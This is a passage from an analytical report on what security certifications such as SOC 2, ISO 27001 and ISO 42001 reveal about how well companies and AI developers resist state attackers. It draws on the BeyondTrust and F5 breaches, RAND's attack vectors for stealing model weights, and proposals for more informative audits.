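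BeyondTrust traced the breach to a flaw in another company's application, which let the intruders into one of BeyondTrust's Amazon cloud accounts, according to Cybersecurity Help's *BeyondTrust December 2024 breach linked to compromised infrastructure API key*. There they found an API key, a string that a program sends to another to show it is authorized to give commands. The key let them reset passwords on customers' copies of Remote Support and then sign in. WA SOC's *BeyondTrust Discloses Data Breach Details* (2025), a notice from the Western Australian government's security centre, reports that 17 customers were affected.

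The US Treasury was among the organizations breached. Choda reports in *BeyondTrust Breach 2024* that the Treasury, in a letter to lawmakers, blamed an attacker sponsored by the Chinese state. The intruders reached some employees' workstations and unclassified documents, according to the part of the letter that The Stack quotes. BeyondTrust told reporters that it first noticed something odd on 2 December and confirmed the problem on 5 December, but the intruders may have entered earlier.

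BeyondTrust cancelled the stolen key and suspended the affected copies of the product. GBHackers' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025) reports that the separate copies BeyondTrust runs under the US government's FedRAMP programme were unaffected. The stricter programme may have helped, or the key may not have worked on those copies.

BeyondTrust's *Remote Support Security in Cloud Whitepaper* (2024), which customers could read before the breach, has a compliance section that cites the ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports of the data centres hosting the product. These documents concern the buildings and equipment more than BeyondTrust's software. The paper also explains that each customer's data sits in its own isolated copy of the product. An auditor could have confirmed that separation, but it gave less protection than it seemed to because one key could reset passwords in several customers'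 copies.

According to the white paper, outside firms also review the source code and run penetration tests. The investigation still found two flaws in BeyondTrust's own products. The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025) reports that CISA listed both as already exploited by attackers, and that BeyondTrust did not name the outside application. Without the name, customers can't tell whether BeyondTrust had failed to install an available update or the flaw had no fix yet.

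### F5's product development systems

F5 makes BIG-IP, a family of products that direct and protect traffic to large organisations' applications. F5 disclosed in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that US-listed companies file after major events, that it had learned on 9 August 2025 of an intrusion by a "highly sophisticated nation-state threat actor". The intruders had long-term access to the systems where F5 develops BIG-IP and to a platform where its engineers share knowledge. They took part of the BIG-IP source code, information about flaws F5 had not yet disclosed, and technical details about a small percentage of customers.

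Details of unfixed flaws are particularly useful to a state because they spare it some of the work of finding zero-days. F5 said it knew of no critical flaws among them and no attacks that used them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that CISA nevertheless gave federal agencies a week to update their F5 products.

The filing omits how the intruders got in, when, and which state sent them. Insurance Journal (2025), citing people whom F5 had briefed, reported that the intruders entered in late 2023 through F5's own software, which the company had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet. The same people said that F5's staff had not followed the security guidelines it gives to customers. F5 declined to comment. If the date is right, the intruders had access for more than a year and a half. According to TechInformed, Bloomberg's sources said that US officials suspected China.

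The Stack reports that F5 automated more of its inventory and software updates, replaced credentials, and tightened the security and monitoring of its development systems. The repairs F5 listed fit the sources' account but only weakly confirm it, because a company might make such changes after any breach.

None of three documents on F5's security certifications mentions the systems on which the company develops BIG-IP. F5's undated web page *ISO 27001, ISO 27017, ISO 27018* lists its Distributed Cloud Services and its global support operation. F5's *SOC 2 Type II*, also undated, lists Distributed Cloud, Bot Defense and Silverline. Applus+'s *Certificado de Conformidad con el Esquema Nacional de Seguridad*, issued under Spain's national security scheme in 2024, before the breach was discovered, covers Distributed Cloud.

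F5 found no evidence that the intruders reached Distributed Cloud or Silverline. This doesn't show that certification protected those services, because the intruders may have wanted only BIG-IP. F5 may also lack the records to be sure. Techzine's *Hackers were two years inside F5*, citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that the intruders lay low for months until the logs of their activity had expired.

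### What the accounts leave out

Two companies disclosed breaches in 2026 with even less detail. The security company Trellix confirmed that someone had accessed part of its source code, but did not say who might be responsible or how long they had had access (The Hacker News, *Trellix Confirms Source Code Breach With Unauthorized Repository Access*, 2026). In November, *SAP investigates suspected attack impacting source code* (Jones, 2026) reported that unknown attackers had reached the business software company SAP's environment on GitHub, a service for storing code. Either attacker could have been a state, a criminal gang or an individual, so neither case is evidence of how certified companies fare against states.

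Companies have reasons to disclose little, since details can help other attackers, interfere with a police investigation or give customers grounds to sue. The US Justice Department decided that F5 should delay its disclosure. But the missing details are often the ones that would show whether an audit could have helped. Investigators obtained Equifax's internal audits and penetration tests, but F5's filing contains no such material, and neither the filing nor Cloudflare's post connects the breach with anything an auditor had examined.

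First accounts also tend to be too reassuring. Cloudflare announced that it had contained the Okta breach, but a month later an intruder used credentials it had missed. Microsoft first reported that email had been stolen, and later that source code was affected too. Neither company was necessarily dishonest, because victims usually learn the extent of a breach slowly. If the logs have expired, a company can truthfully report "no evidence of access" even if an intruder did get in.

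A victim also has some incentive to blame a state, since customers may forgive a breach by an intelligence service more readily than one by an amateur. Neither Cloudflare nor F5 published the evidence for its attribution. F5 made its claim in a filing to a regulator that punishes false statements, which is a reason to take it seriously.

### Eight intrusions compared

The last column of the table classifies the main weakness. "Lapse" means staff failed to carry out an ordinary control of the kind auditors examine. "Outside the scope" means the audit did not cover the affected system. "Beyond the criteria" means a company could have the weakness and still satisfy the standard.

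| Case | Certificate | State named, and by whom | Way in | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthem, 2014–15 | HITRUST | Unnamed foreign government, by US state insurance regulators | Phishing email at a subsidiary | Outside the scope, according to HITRUST |
| Equifax, 2017 | ISO 27001 for its global operations; SOC 2 Type 2; PCI DSS | China, by the US Justice Department; China denies it | Published flaw with a free fix | Lapse in an audited control |
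| Microsoft cloud email, 2023 | ISO 27001 including Exchange Online; SOC 2 mainly on Azure | China, by the Cyber Safety Review Board | Stolen signing key and a flaw in checking tokens | Beyond the criteria (token flaw); lapse (old key), perhaps outside the scope |
| SK Telecom, 2021–25 | ISMS-P, scope unclear | None | Login details stored as plain text | Lapse, perhaps outside the scope |
| Cloudflare, 2023 | Not mentioned in its account | Unnamed state, by Cloudflare | Leaked credentials it had not replaced | Lapse; unclear whether audited |
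| Microsoft corporate email, 2023–24 | ISO 27001 including Exchange Online | Russia, by Microsoft | Guessed password, no second factor | Lapse, probably outside the scope |
| BeyondTrust, 2024 | ISO 27001; SOC 2 Type 1 from 2020 | China, by the US Treasury | Flaw in another company's application, then a stolen key | Beyond the criteria, or a lapse if a fix was available |
| F5, 2023–25 | ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2 for some services, by its undated pages | Unnamed state, by F5 | Its own software, left exposed, according to people it briefed | Lapse outside the scope |

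Some of these classifications could change with better information, for example if BeyondTrust named the application or F5 published its audit scope for 2023.

### Whether audits of the basics raise a state's costs

The strongest argument for certification is that audits push companies to fix ordinary lapses, such as missing two-factor authentication or an old, unpatched flaw. State attackers often use these lapses because zero-days cost more and states would rather save them. Certified companies should therefore be harder to attack, even for a state.

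The evidence mostly supports the first half of this argument. Seven of the eight intrusions have been blamed on a state, and in four of those seven the attackers got in through an ordinary lapse: Equifax, Cloudflare, Microsoft's corporate email and, if the unnamed sources are right, F5. Anthem's intruders used a phishing email, also an ordinary method. Only the 2023 theft at Microsoft clearly depended on a flaw the company did not know about, though BeyondTrust may be a second example.

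The second half, that audits remove the lapses, has less support. Equifax's certifier had audited the company's process for installing updates, and thousands of updates were still overdue. The auditors probably did not examine Microsoft's test account or F5's development systems. Both companies presumably knew how to run the relevant controls, since Microsoft sells multi-factor authentication and F5 publishes the guidelines that its staff ignored. The problem was applying the controls everywhere, and an audit with a limited scope and a small sample is poorly suited to checking that.

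Still, fixing most lapses could matter even if a few remain. In a hypothetical example, an attacker tries one way into a company after another, each with a 5 per cent chance of working. Audits of the basics cut that chance to 0.5 per cent.

| | 5% chance per attempt | 0.5% chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur who makes 10 attempts | 40% get in | 5% get in |
| State that makes 1,000 attempts | Almost 100% | 99% |
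| State that must stop if caught, with a 1% chance of being caught at each failure | 84% | 33% |

The amateur's chances fall by seven-eighths. The state in the second row still gets in, but it needs 200 attempts on average instead of 20, which raises its costs. In the third row, good basic security protects the company much better, because each failed attempt may expose the attacker.

The defence of certification is therefore most convincing for companies that notice failed attempts and act on them. Cloudflare comes closest among the eight. Its security keys and firewalls made the intruder keep trying, and one of those moves set off an alert. Microsoft and F5 took far longer to notice. The third row also makes the defence look stronger than it is, since a state can come back after being caught. According to Vumetric's *What Microsoft's latest email breach says about this IT security heavyweight*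 (2024), the email breach was Midnight Blizzard's second intrusion at Microsoft since 2020.

The example also assumes that audits reduce lapses tenfold. The eight cases don't support that number or any other, because nobody knows how many lapses these companies would have had without their audits.

### What a list of breaches cannot show

The number of certified companies in the table does not show that certificates are useless. If 95 per cent of large suppliers held a certificate and certificates made no difference, about 95 per cent of breached suppliers would hold one too. If certificates halved the risk of a breach, the share would still be about 90 per cent. In a list of eight companies, that is an average of 7.6 certified companies or 7.2, a difference too small to detect.

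The list also omits failed attacks. If a state gave up on a company because every account had a second factor, the company may never have noticed, and even if it did, it would have had little reason to publish a report. Among these cases, Cloudflare's post comes closest to a report of a successful defence, and Cloudflare wrote it because the intruder had got in. To estimate a breach rate, a researcher would need to know how many companies states attacked and how many they breached, both with and without certificates.

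The known cases also leave out undiscovered intrusions, which probably distorts the argument about ordinary lapses. A victim who finds an intruder can often trace a guessed password or an old flaw, but a zero-day or a bribed employee is harder to trace. Microsoft, for example, had not worked out how its signing key was stolen when the official review ended. Intruders who can afford zero-days or bribes may also be less likely to make the mistake that exposes them. The share of state operations that begin with an ordinary lapse may therefore be well below the four in seven among the known cases.

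Still, one good counterexample from the list is enough to refute the claim that a certified company is safe from state attackers. Equifax is one if the US charges against members of the Chinese military are correct, because its certifier had audited the process that failed. BeyondTrust, breached seven years later, is probably another, because its certificate covered the product line through which intruders reached the US Treasury. Cloudflare does not count because its account mentions no certificate, nor do Anthem and F5, where the intruders seem to have entered systems outside the audit.

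## What AI developers' certificates cover and what they leave out

AI developers, like Equifax and BeyondTrust, get certified because their business customers want to know that their data is safe. Outsiders who worry about state attackers are usually concerned with a different asset, the developer's model weights. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In 2024, it estimated that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.

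RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and it cites news reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Neither leak is known to have involved a state.

### What five developers publish

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a grid of products and audit programmes updated on 28 July 2026, is the most detailed public statement of scope. Six of the eight business products have ticks for SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and the related privacy standard ISO 27701, and the other two have ticks for two of the three. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* gives the period and the four categories that the latest SOC 2 report covers.

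Anthropic lists its attestations on an undated support page about commercial products such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API. Texas approves cloud services through TX-RAMP, whose *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) places Claude for Enterprise in a production environment that has had a Type 2 examination. Google Cloud (2026) has a table of its services and the certificates and reports that cover each one.

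The other two developers publish less. SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, which makes the Grok models, claims a Type 2 SOC 2 report on *Security*, a page of answers for customers, but gives no scope. Mistral, a French developer, claims a Type 2 report and ISO 27001 certification on a help page that gives neither a date nor a scope.

| Developer | Attestation | Date | Stated scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SOC 2 Type 2 | July 2025 to June 2026 | Products on its list, such as the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex |
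| OpenAI | ISO 27001 | Listed July 2026 | Mostly the same products |
| OpenAI | FedRAMP Moderate | Listed July 2026 | Government versions of ChatGPT and the API |
| OpenAI | ISO 42001 | Undated | Consumer and business AI products and models |
| Anthropic | SOC 2 Type 2 | Mentioned April 2026 | Production environment that hosts Claude for Enterprise |
| Anthropic | ISO 27001 | Undated | Commercial products |
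| Anthropic | ISO 42001 | January 2025 | Its AI management system |
| Google | ISO 27001; SOC 1, 2 and 3 | Listed July 2026 | Google Cloud services, one by one |
| Google | ISO 42001 | December 2024 | Google Cloud's AI management system |
| SpaceXSI | SOC 2 Type 2 | Claimed October 2026 | None given |
| Mistral | SOC 2 Type 2; ISO 27001 | Undated | None given |

Some descriptions of these attestations are easy to misread. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page says that the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry has "evaluated" its business products, but the badge below calls this a self-assessment. SpaceXSI has a similar entry for Grok. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) shows that Grok joined the registry in January 2026 with a questionnaire that a company answers with "yes", "no" or "not applicable".

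Google's table has a separate column for services covered by a penetration testing report. In the August 2025 edition, Google Cloud (2025) marked its database service Firestore in all four columns. Google marked generative AI on Vertex AI, its platform for AI developers, for the ISO certificates and SOC reports but apparently not for penetration testing. Google may well have tested the service, but a customer could not have assumed so from the ISO and SOC marks.

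### Where the weights are

OpenAI's grid lists only products and services for customers. No row covers the clusters where OpenAI trains models, the storage where it keeps finished weights, or its research staff. Anthropic's and Google's stated scopes for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 also concern products or the systems behind them.

Auditors may still examine some of the machines that hold weights. A server needs a model's weights in memory to answer a customer's request, so an auditor who examines the API is examining a system that contains the weights, even if the report doesn't mention them. Controls on who can log in to those servers, and on how staff change the software, protect the weights as well as the customers' data.

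A developer usually has more than one copy of a model's weights. Training software saves them at intervals so that a hardware failure doesn't waste weeks of work, and researchers copy them to run experiments. RAND includes "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" in its list of ways to steal weights. If an audit covers the production servers but not the research cluster, a thief can take the research copy while the auditor's opinion on the production servers remains correct. F5's undated lists of certified services similarly leave out the development systems from which intruders took its source code.

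Research staff are a separate problem because they know things worth stealing even without the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An employee can reveal such an algorithm in a conversation or a conference talk. The people they consulted rated human routes like these as highly feasible for every grade of attacker, from OC1 to OC5.

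Some company-wide controls do apply to researchers. According to SpaceXSI's *Trust & Security*, all employees take security training every year and the company encrypts its laptops. An auditor can check the attendance records and the laptop settings, but these won't show whether a researcher would recognise an intelligence officer posing as a recruiter.

A developer's audit may also leave out its cloud suppliers. OpenAI runs its products on outside cloud providers, and its auditor may have excluded them, in which case the evidence about the buildings and hardware is in the providers' own reports. SpaceXSI has dedicated data centres but stores customers' archived data with Amazon. Google is its own cloud provider, but the services in its table do not include Google DeepMind, the research laboratory that builds its models. In *Is Google AI Studio ISO 27001/SOC2 certified?*, an undated thread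 on Google's developer forum, the user wdym reported finding no attestation reports for the laboratory or for AI Studio, Google's tool for trying out models. The reply was that AI Studio is not certified under ISO 27001 and that organisations needing a certified service should use Vertex AI.

### Confidentiality, and who can read the report

OpenAI's SOC 2 report covers the confidentiality category, which could in principle bring model weights into the audit. Under the AICPA's definition, confidential information can include a company's own trade secrets and intellectual property as well as customers' files. A developer could designate its weights as confidential and promise customers to protect them, and the auditor would then have to consider whether the developer's controls were adequate to meet that commitment.

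OpenAI states publicly that it is committed to protecting "our customer and user data, models, and products". Its auditor may have treated this as a commitment about weights, depending on how the full report describes the system. Either way, the commitment would be hard to test because it doesn't specify what the models need protecting from.

Few outsiders can check whether an audit covered model weights, because developers restrict access to the full reports. OpenAI shows its report to authenticated users of its portal. SpaceXSI refers customers to its trust centre once they have signed a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic and Mistral supply documents on request. A large customer may therefore know that a developer's weights are in scope while a researcher or legislator does not. Auditors may have examined the weights even if the public pages don't mention them.

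An organization can publish its report, though, as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has done online. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) covers one platform and only security, and it is a Type 1 report on the design of controls as of 1 August 2025. METR has less to keep secret than a developer with a large commercial service, and a developer might reasonably remove some details before publishing. Publishing even the title page would resolve several questions that the developers' public pages leave open.

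### What ISO 42001 adds

OpenAI gives a wider scope for its ISO 42001 certificate than for its security audits. The certificate's scope covers consumer as well as business products, and it is the only one in the table that mentions "models".

But the certificate covers a management system for AI. When Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate, issued by Schellman, it listed testing and monitoring, information for users, defined responsibilities, and policies for "ethical, secure and accountable" development. A developer could satisfy an auditor on all four and still have weights that an OC3 team could steal.

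Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Google values it as a framework and a checklist. Manfra (2024), who announced Google Cloud's certificate as its head of risk and compliance, likewise presents the standard as a framework for the challenges of AI. An auditor would expect a certified developer to have a process for identifying risks such as model theft, but, as under ISO 27001, the developer decides how much risk it will accept.

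Anthropic has described its accredited certifications as "independent validation of our risk frameworks". This is fair if it means that an outsider confirmed the frameworks exist and that staff follow them, but it would be an overstatement if readers took it to mean that an outsider had judged the frameworks strong enough. The public record does little to clarify what was validated, because the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) lists the certificate and a date, 21 October 2025, but no scope.

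### RAND's attack routes and an auditor's tests

RAND's list of 38 attack vectors for stealing model weights, grouped into nine categories, offers a more systematic comparison. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real-world use, if most experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts testified to secret cases.

The experts then scored, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each vector was for each grade of attacker against an average technology company with only basic security. RAND generally assigned a defence to the lowest security level at which the matching attacker scored above 1. For example, if criminal syndicates can use a method, the defence against it belongs at SL3 or lower.

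The table below covers eight of the vectors. Some of the measures come from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, whose levels for research secrets build on those for weights. RAND didn't compare the vectors with commercial audits, so the last column is a judgement based on the text of the two standards and on how auditors usually work.

| Attack vector | Measures in RAND's levels | SOC 2 or ISO 27001 auditor |
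|---|---|---|
| Flaws that already have a fix | Industry best practice applied everywhere (SL2) | Would examine how the company installs updates |
| Exposed credentials | Best practice (SL2); two independent layers of defence (SL3) | Would examine sign-in and access reviews |
| Less secure copies of the weights | Interfaces that let staff use weights without copying them (SL3) | Might examine, if the copies are in scope |
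| Outside code built into the company's own | Supply chain assurance (research secrets, level 3) | Might examine the approval process, seldom the code |
| Planted employees | Insider-threat programme (SL3); government-standard vetting (research secrets, levels 4 and 5) | Might examine background checks |
| A stock of zero-days | Four layers of defence and hardware protection (SL4); eight layers (SL5) | Would not examine resistance to them |
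| Signals that leak from equipment | Shielded facilities (research secrets, levels 4 and 5) | Normally would not examine |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | Isolation of the weights (SL5) | Would not examine, since the certified products are online |

Audits are most useful in the first two rows, which are important. Only eight of the 38 vectors are likely to be infeasible for every attacker up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Most of the vectors are therefore not exclusive to states, and a state would also use an exposed password if it found one.

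In the middle rows, an auditor may examine the right subject without learning whether the defence works. For example, an intelligence service might help a talented engineer with a real degree, good references and no criminal record get a job at an AI developer. The company runs its background check, and the auditor finds the form in the file. The auditor can then conclude that the control operated effectively, even though it did not detect the engineer's link to the intelligence service.

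The experts' views divide in much the same way. They largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks but disagreed far more about human intelligence operations, physical access, supply chains and unusual ways of reaching data. An auditor who wanted to test a developer against the lower half of the table would therefore have neither the time nor an agreed benchmark. The experts also agreed that the feasibility of attacks specific to AI systems was very uncertain.

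### A control that auditors could test easily

Auditors could use their existing methods to check some of the measures against weight theft. RAND points out that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which makes their theft easier to notice or prevent than that of a design an engineer can memorize. A developer can exploit this by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Customers mostly receive text, which takes little capacity.

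If a hypothetical model's weights fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, a thief could copy them in about four and a half hours over a connection that carries a billion bits a second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to a million bits a second, the same theft takes about 185 days. An OC4 team has a year, so it could still finish, but the defenders would have about six months rather than a few hours to notice a steady flow of data.

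An auditor could read the limit's setting, watch someone try to exceed it, and check that nobody raised it during the year. This is no harder than testing a password rule. But the auditor will do it only if the developer names the limit as one of its controls and includes the machines in the audit's scope.

SpaceXSI's public list of practices shows how much a certificate's coverage depends on what the company sets out to protect. The long list includes weekly vulnerability scans, daily database backups and a yearly outside penetration test of the "production application", but no item mentions model weights. The company keeps security logs for 180 days and data access logs for 365, which is long enough for most customer disputes but might not be enough to trace an intruder who got in two years ago.

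### Attackers in the developers' safety frameworks

Developers are more specific about state attackers in their safety frameworks, which match a model's dangers to the precautions they intend to take. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, set out an "ASL-3" security standard meant to withstand attackers including criminal groups, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The standard did not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance with new attack methods or a compromised insider.

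Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 used RAND's scale to recommend a security level for each dangerous capability. The levels ranged from SL2 for substantial help with cyberattacks to SL4 for the full automation of AI research. SL4 is aimed at leading state attackers.

These documents specify who the intruder is, which the Trust Services Criteria leave open. Anthropic's exclusion is especially useful because outsiders could learn from it that the company was not claiming to stop a targeted state operation at that level. They would not learn this from a SOC 2 report on the company.

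The frameworks have the opposite weakness, because they set out what a developer intends or believes it has achieved, and no accountant signs them. RAND says that when a company draws up its threat model entirely internally, one security team's idiosyncratic view could affect far more people than the company's shareholders. It argues that developers and outsiders need a shared understanding of how particular measures translate into actual security.

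An outsider who reads a developer's SL3 target alongside its clean SOC 2 report can't conclude that the developer reached the target, unless the developer gave that target to the auditor. The auditor tested the controls behind the company's business products against its promises to customers, while the SL3 target is about protecting the developer's model weights from a criminal syndicate.

### Whether to count certificates as evidence

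There is a reasonable case for counting certificates when assessing an AI developer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to obtain the developer's SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 reports, if they exist, as evidence that it undergoes independent assessment. Using these reports saves auditors from repeating work that has already been done properly. An assessor would also want to know if a developer can't keep its access lists in order, because such a developer is unlikely to stop an intelligence service.

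The guidelines require the auditor to check the report's contents rather than just credit the developer for having one. The auditor should confirm that the training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure were in scope, and check whether the developer fixed the problems found earlier.

Others treat the commercial standards as a minimum. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) interviewed experts and examined seven US security compliance regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They sketched four ways to improve security at AI developers, including a voluntary certification run by the industry. They rated the security this certification would achieve as "medium-low", because the people running a scheme that needs volunteers have reason to keep its requirements lenient. The rating is a judgement about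 a scheme that doesn't exist yet, but the argument applies at least as strongly to SOC 2, which was not designed for AI developers.

In a disclaimer on an ISO 27001 certificate for Google's advertising business, EY CertifyPoint (2025) stated that, because it assesses only samples, the certificate offers no assurance about how well the company actually performs. Anyone who gives a developer credit for such a certificate in a security rating is therefore claiming more for it than the certifier does.

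The two positions are easier to reconcile once it is clear what someone wants to know about a developer. A hospital choosing an AI model for its patient records wants to know whether the developer handles customer data carefully, and a recent Type 2 report on that product is good evidence. A government may want to know which developer a foreign intelligence service could steal from, and the same report is not necessarily good evidence of that.

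All five developers in the table claim a Type 2 SOC 2 report. A rating that gives each of them a point for it raises every score by one and leaves the order unchanged. Evidence that would appear whether or not a developer could withstand a state attacker has a likelihood ratio of 1. If a sixth developer had no report, that might be a bad sign, but it would not help anyone choose among the other five.

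ISO 27001 looks slightly more promising because SpaceXSI's public answer mentions only SOC 2. But the company offers customers a fuller list of certifications under a confidentiality agreement, so it may hold an ISO certificate that it doesn't mention publicly. An outsider could therefore be wrong to mark it down.

The scope and results of developers' audit reports could distinguish them better than the mere fact of having one. Reports may differ in whether they cover the training cluster and in how many exceptions the auditor found, but the people who compile public ratings usually know only that a report exists.

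### What would make an attestation informative

The simplest improvement is to include the weights in the audit's scope. A developer could state that the audit covers every system that stores or can read the weights of its most capable models, including research copies and saved versions from training. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines already suggest how an auditor could check that nothing is missing, by comparing the developer's inventory of models with its training logs and deployment systems. A training run that appears in the logs but not in the inventory may have left an unprotected copy of the weights.

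The guidelines are less complete on theft itself. Under them, the auditor checks that weights and saved versions carry a digital signature and that the developer validates them before deployment. A signature reveals whether someone has altered the file but doesn't stop anyone from copying it. Another item covers whether the company's API protections include measures against model theft, but it doesn't specify what grade of attacker those measures should withstand.

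An informative attestation also needs that grade. Readers can compare a claim such as "The auditor assessed the protection of the weights against OC3" across developers, and experts can dispute it. Common Criteria laboratories have reported results in this form for decades, though for products rather than companies. RAND's scale would need more detail before auditors could use it consistently, and SL3 would be the natural place to start because RAND's experts agreed more about less capable attackers.

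An auditor also needs to have someone attack the defences to find out whether they work. How much this reveals depends on the testers. In the hypothetical example below, 5 per cent of developers could withstand an OC4 operation, and those developers stop the testers from reaching the weights 95 per cent of the time.

| Testers | Chance that they fail against a weaker developer | Likelihood ratio if they fail | Probability that the developer could withstand OC4 |
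|---|---|---|---|
| Two people for two weeks | 80% | 1.2 | 6% |
| Ten people for several months | 30% | 3.2 | 14% |
| A hundred people for a year | 5% | 19 | 50% |

The short test hardly changes the estimate, because most developers with weaker security would pass it too. The long test is far more informative but expensive. RAND puts the budget of an OC4 operation at up to $10 million, about 5 per cent of the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra, so a developer that spends that much on a single model could afford the test.

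More money would not remove all the limits on private testing. Private testers can't lawfully blackmail an employee or tap a telephone exchange, and few have zero-days available to use in a test. Mitch and colleagues include "independent government penetration testing" in the strictest of their four options, alongside inspections, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Government testers may know methods that private firms don't. They would also learn a developer's weaknesses, which might alarm a foreign customer, especially since intelligence services may want to exploit them.

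Finally, outsiders need to see some of the results. Publishing an unfixed flaw would help thieves, but a developer could publish the scope of the test, how many testers there were, how long they had, which methods they were forbidden to use, and whether they reached the weights. It could publish the flaws after fixing them. Publishing a failed test would embarrass the developer, but it would make the next test's results more believable.

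The remaining difficulty is getting developers to take part. Mitch and colleagues compare three compliance regimes. They think that industry certification offers the weakest incentive, and that making approval a condition of selling to the federal government would reach only companies that want those sales. The strictest regime would need a new law and would apply to every developer of high-risk models. They expect it to provide the most security, including against states, but also to impose the highest costs. In their view, the choice depends on how dangerous one thinks the models will become.

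Making the attestation compulsory would also mean that every developer had been through the process, as nearly all of them already have with SOC 2. Only the grade each developer reached, and any failures, would then distinguish them. Mitch and colleagues provide for this with public disclosure of noncompliance. Without it, a regulator might know that one developer had reached SL4 and another had failed at SL3, while the public knew only that both had "completed a government security assessment".
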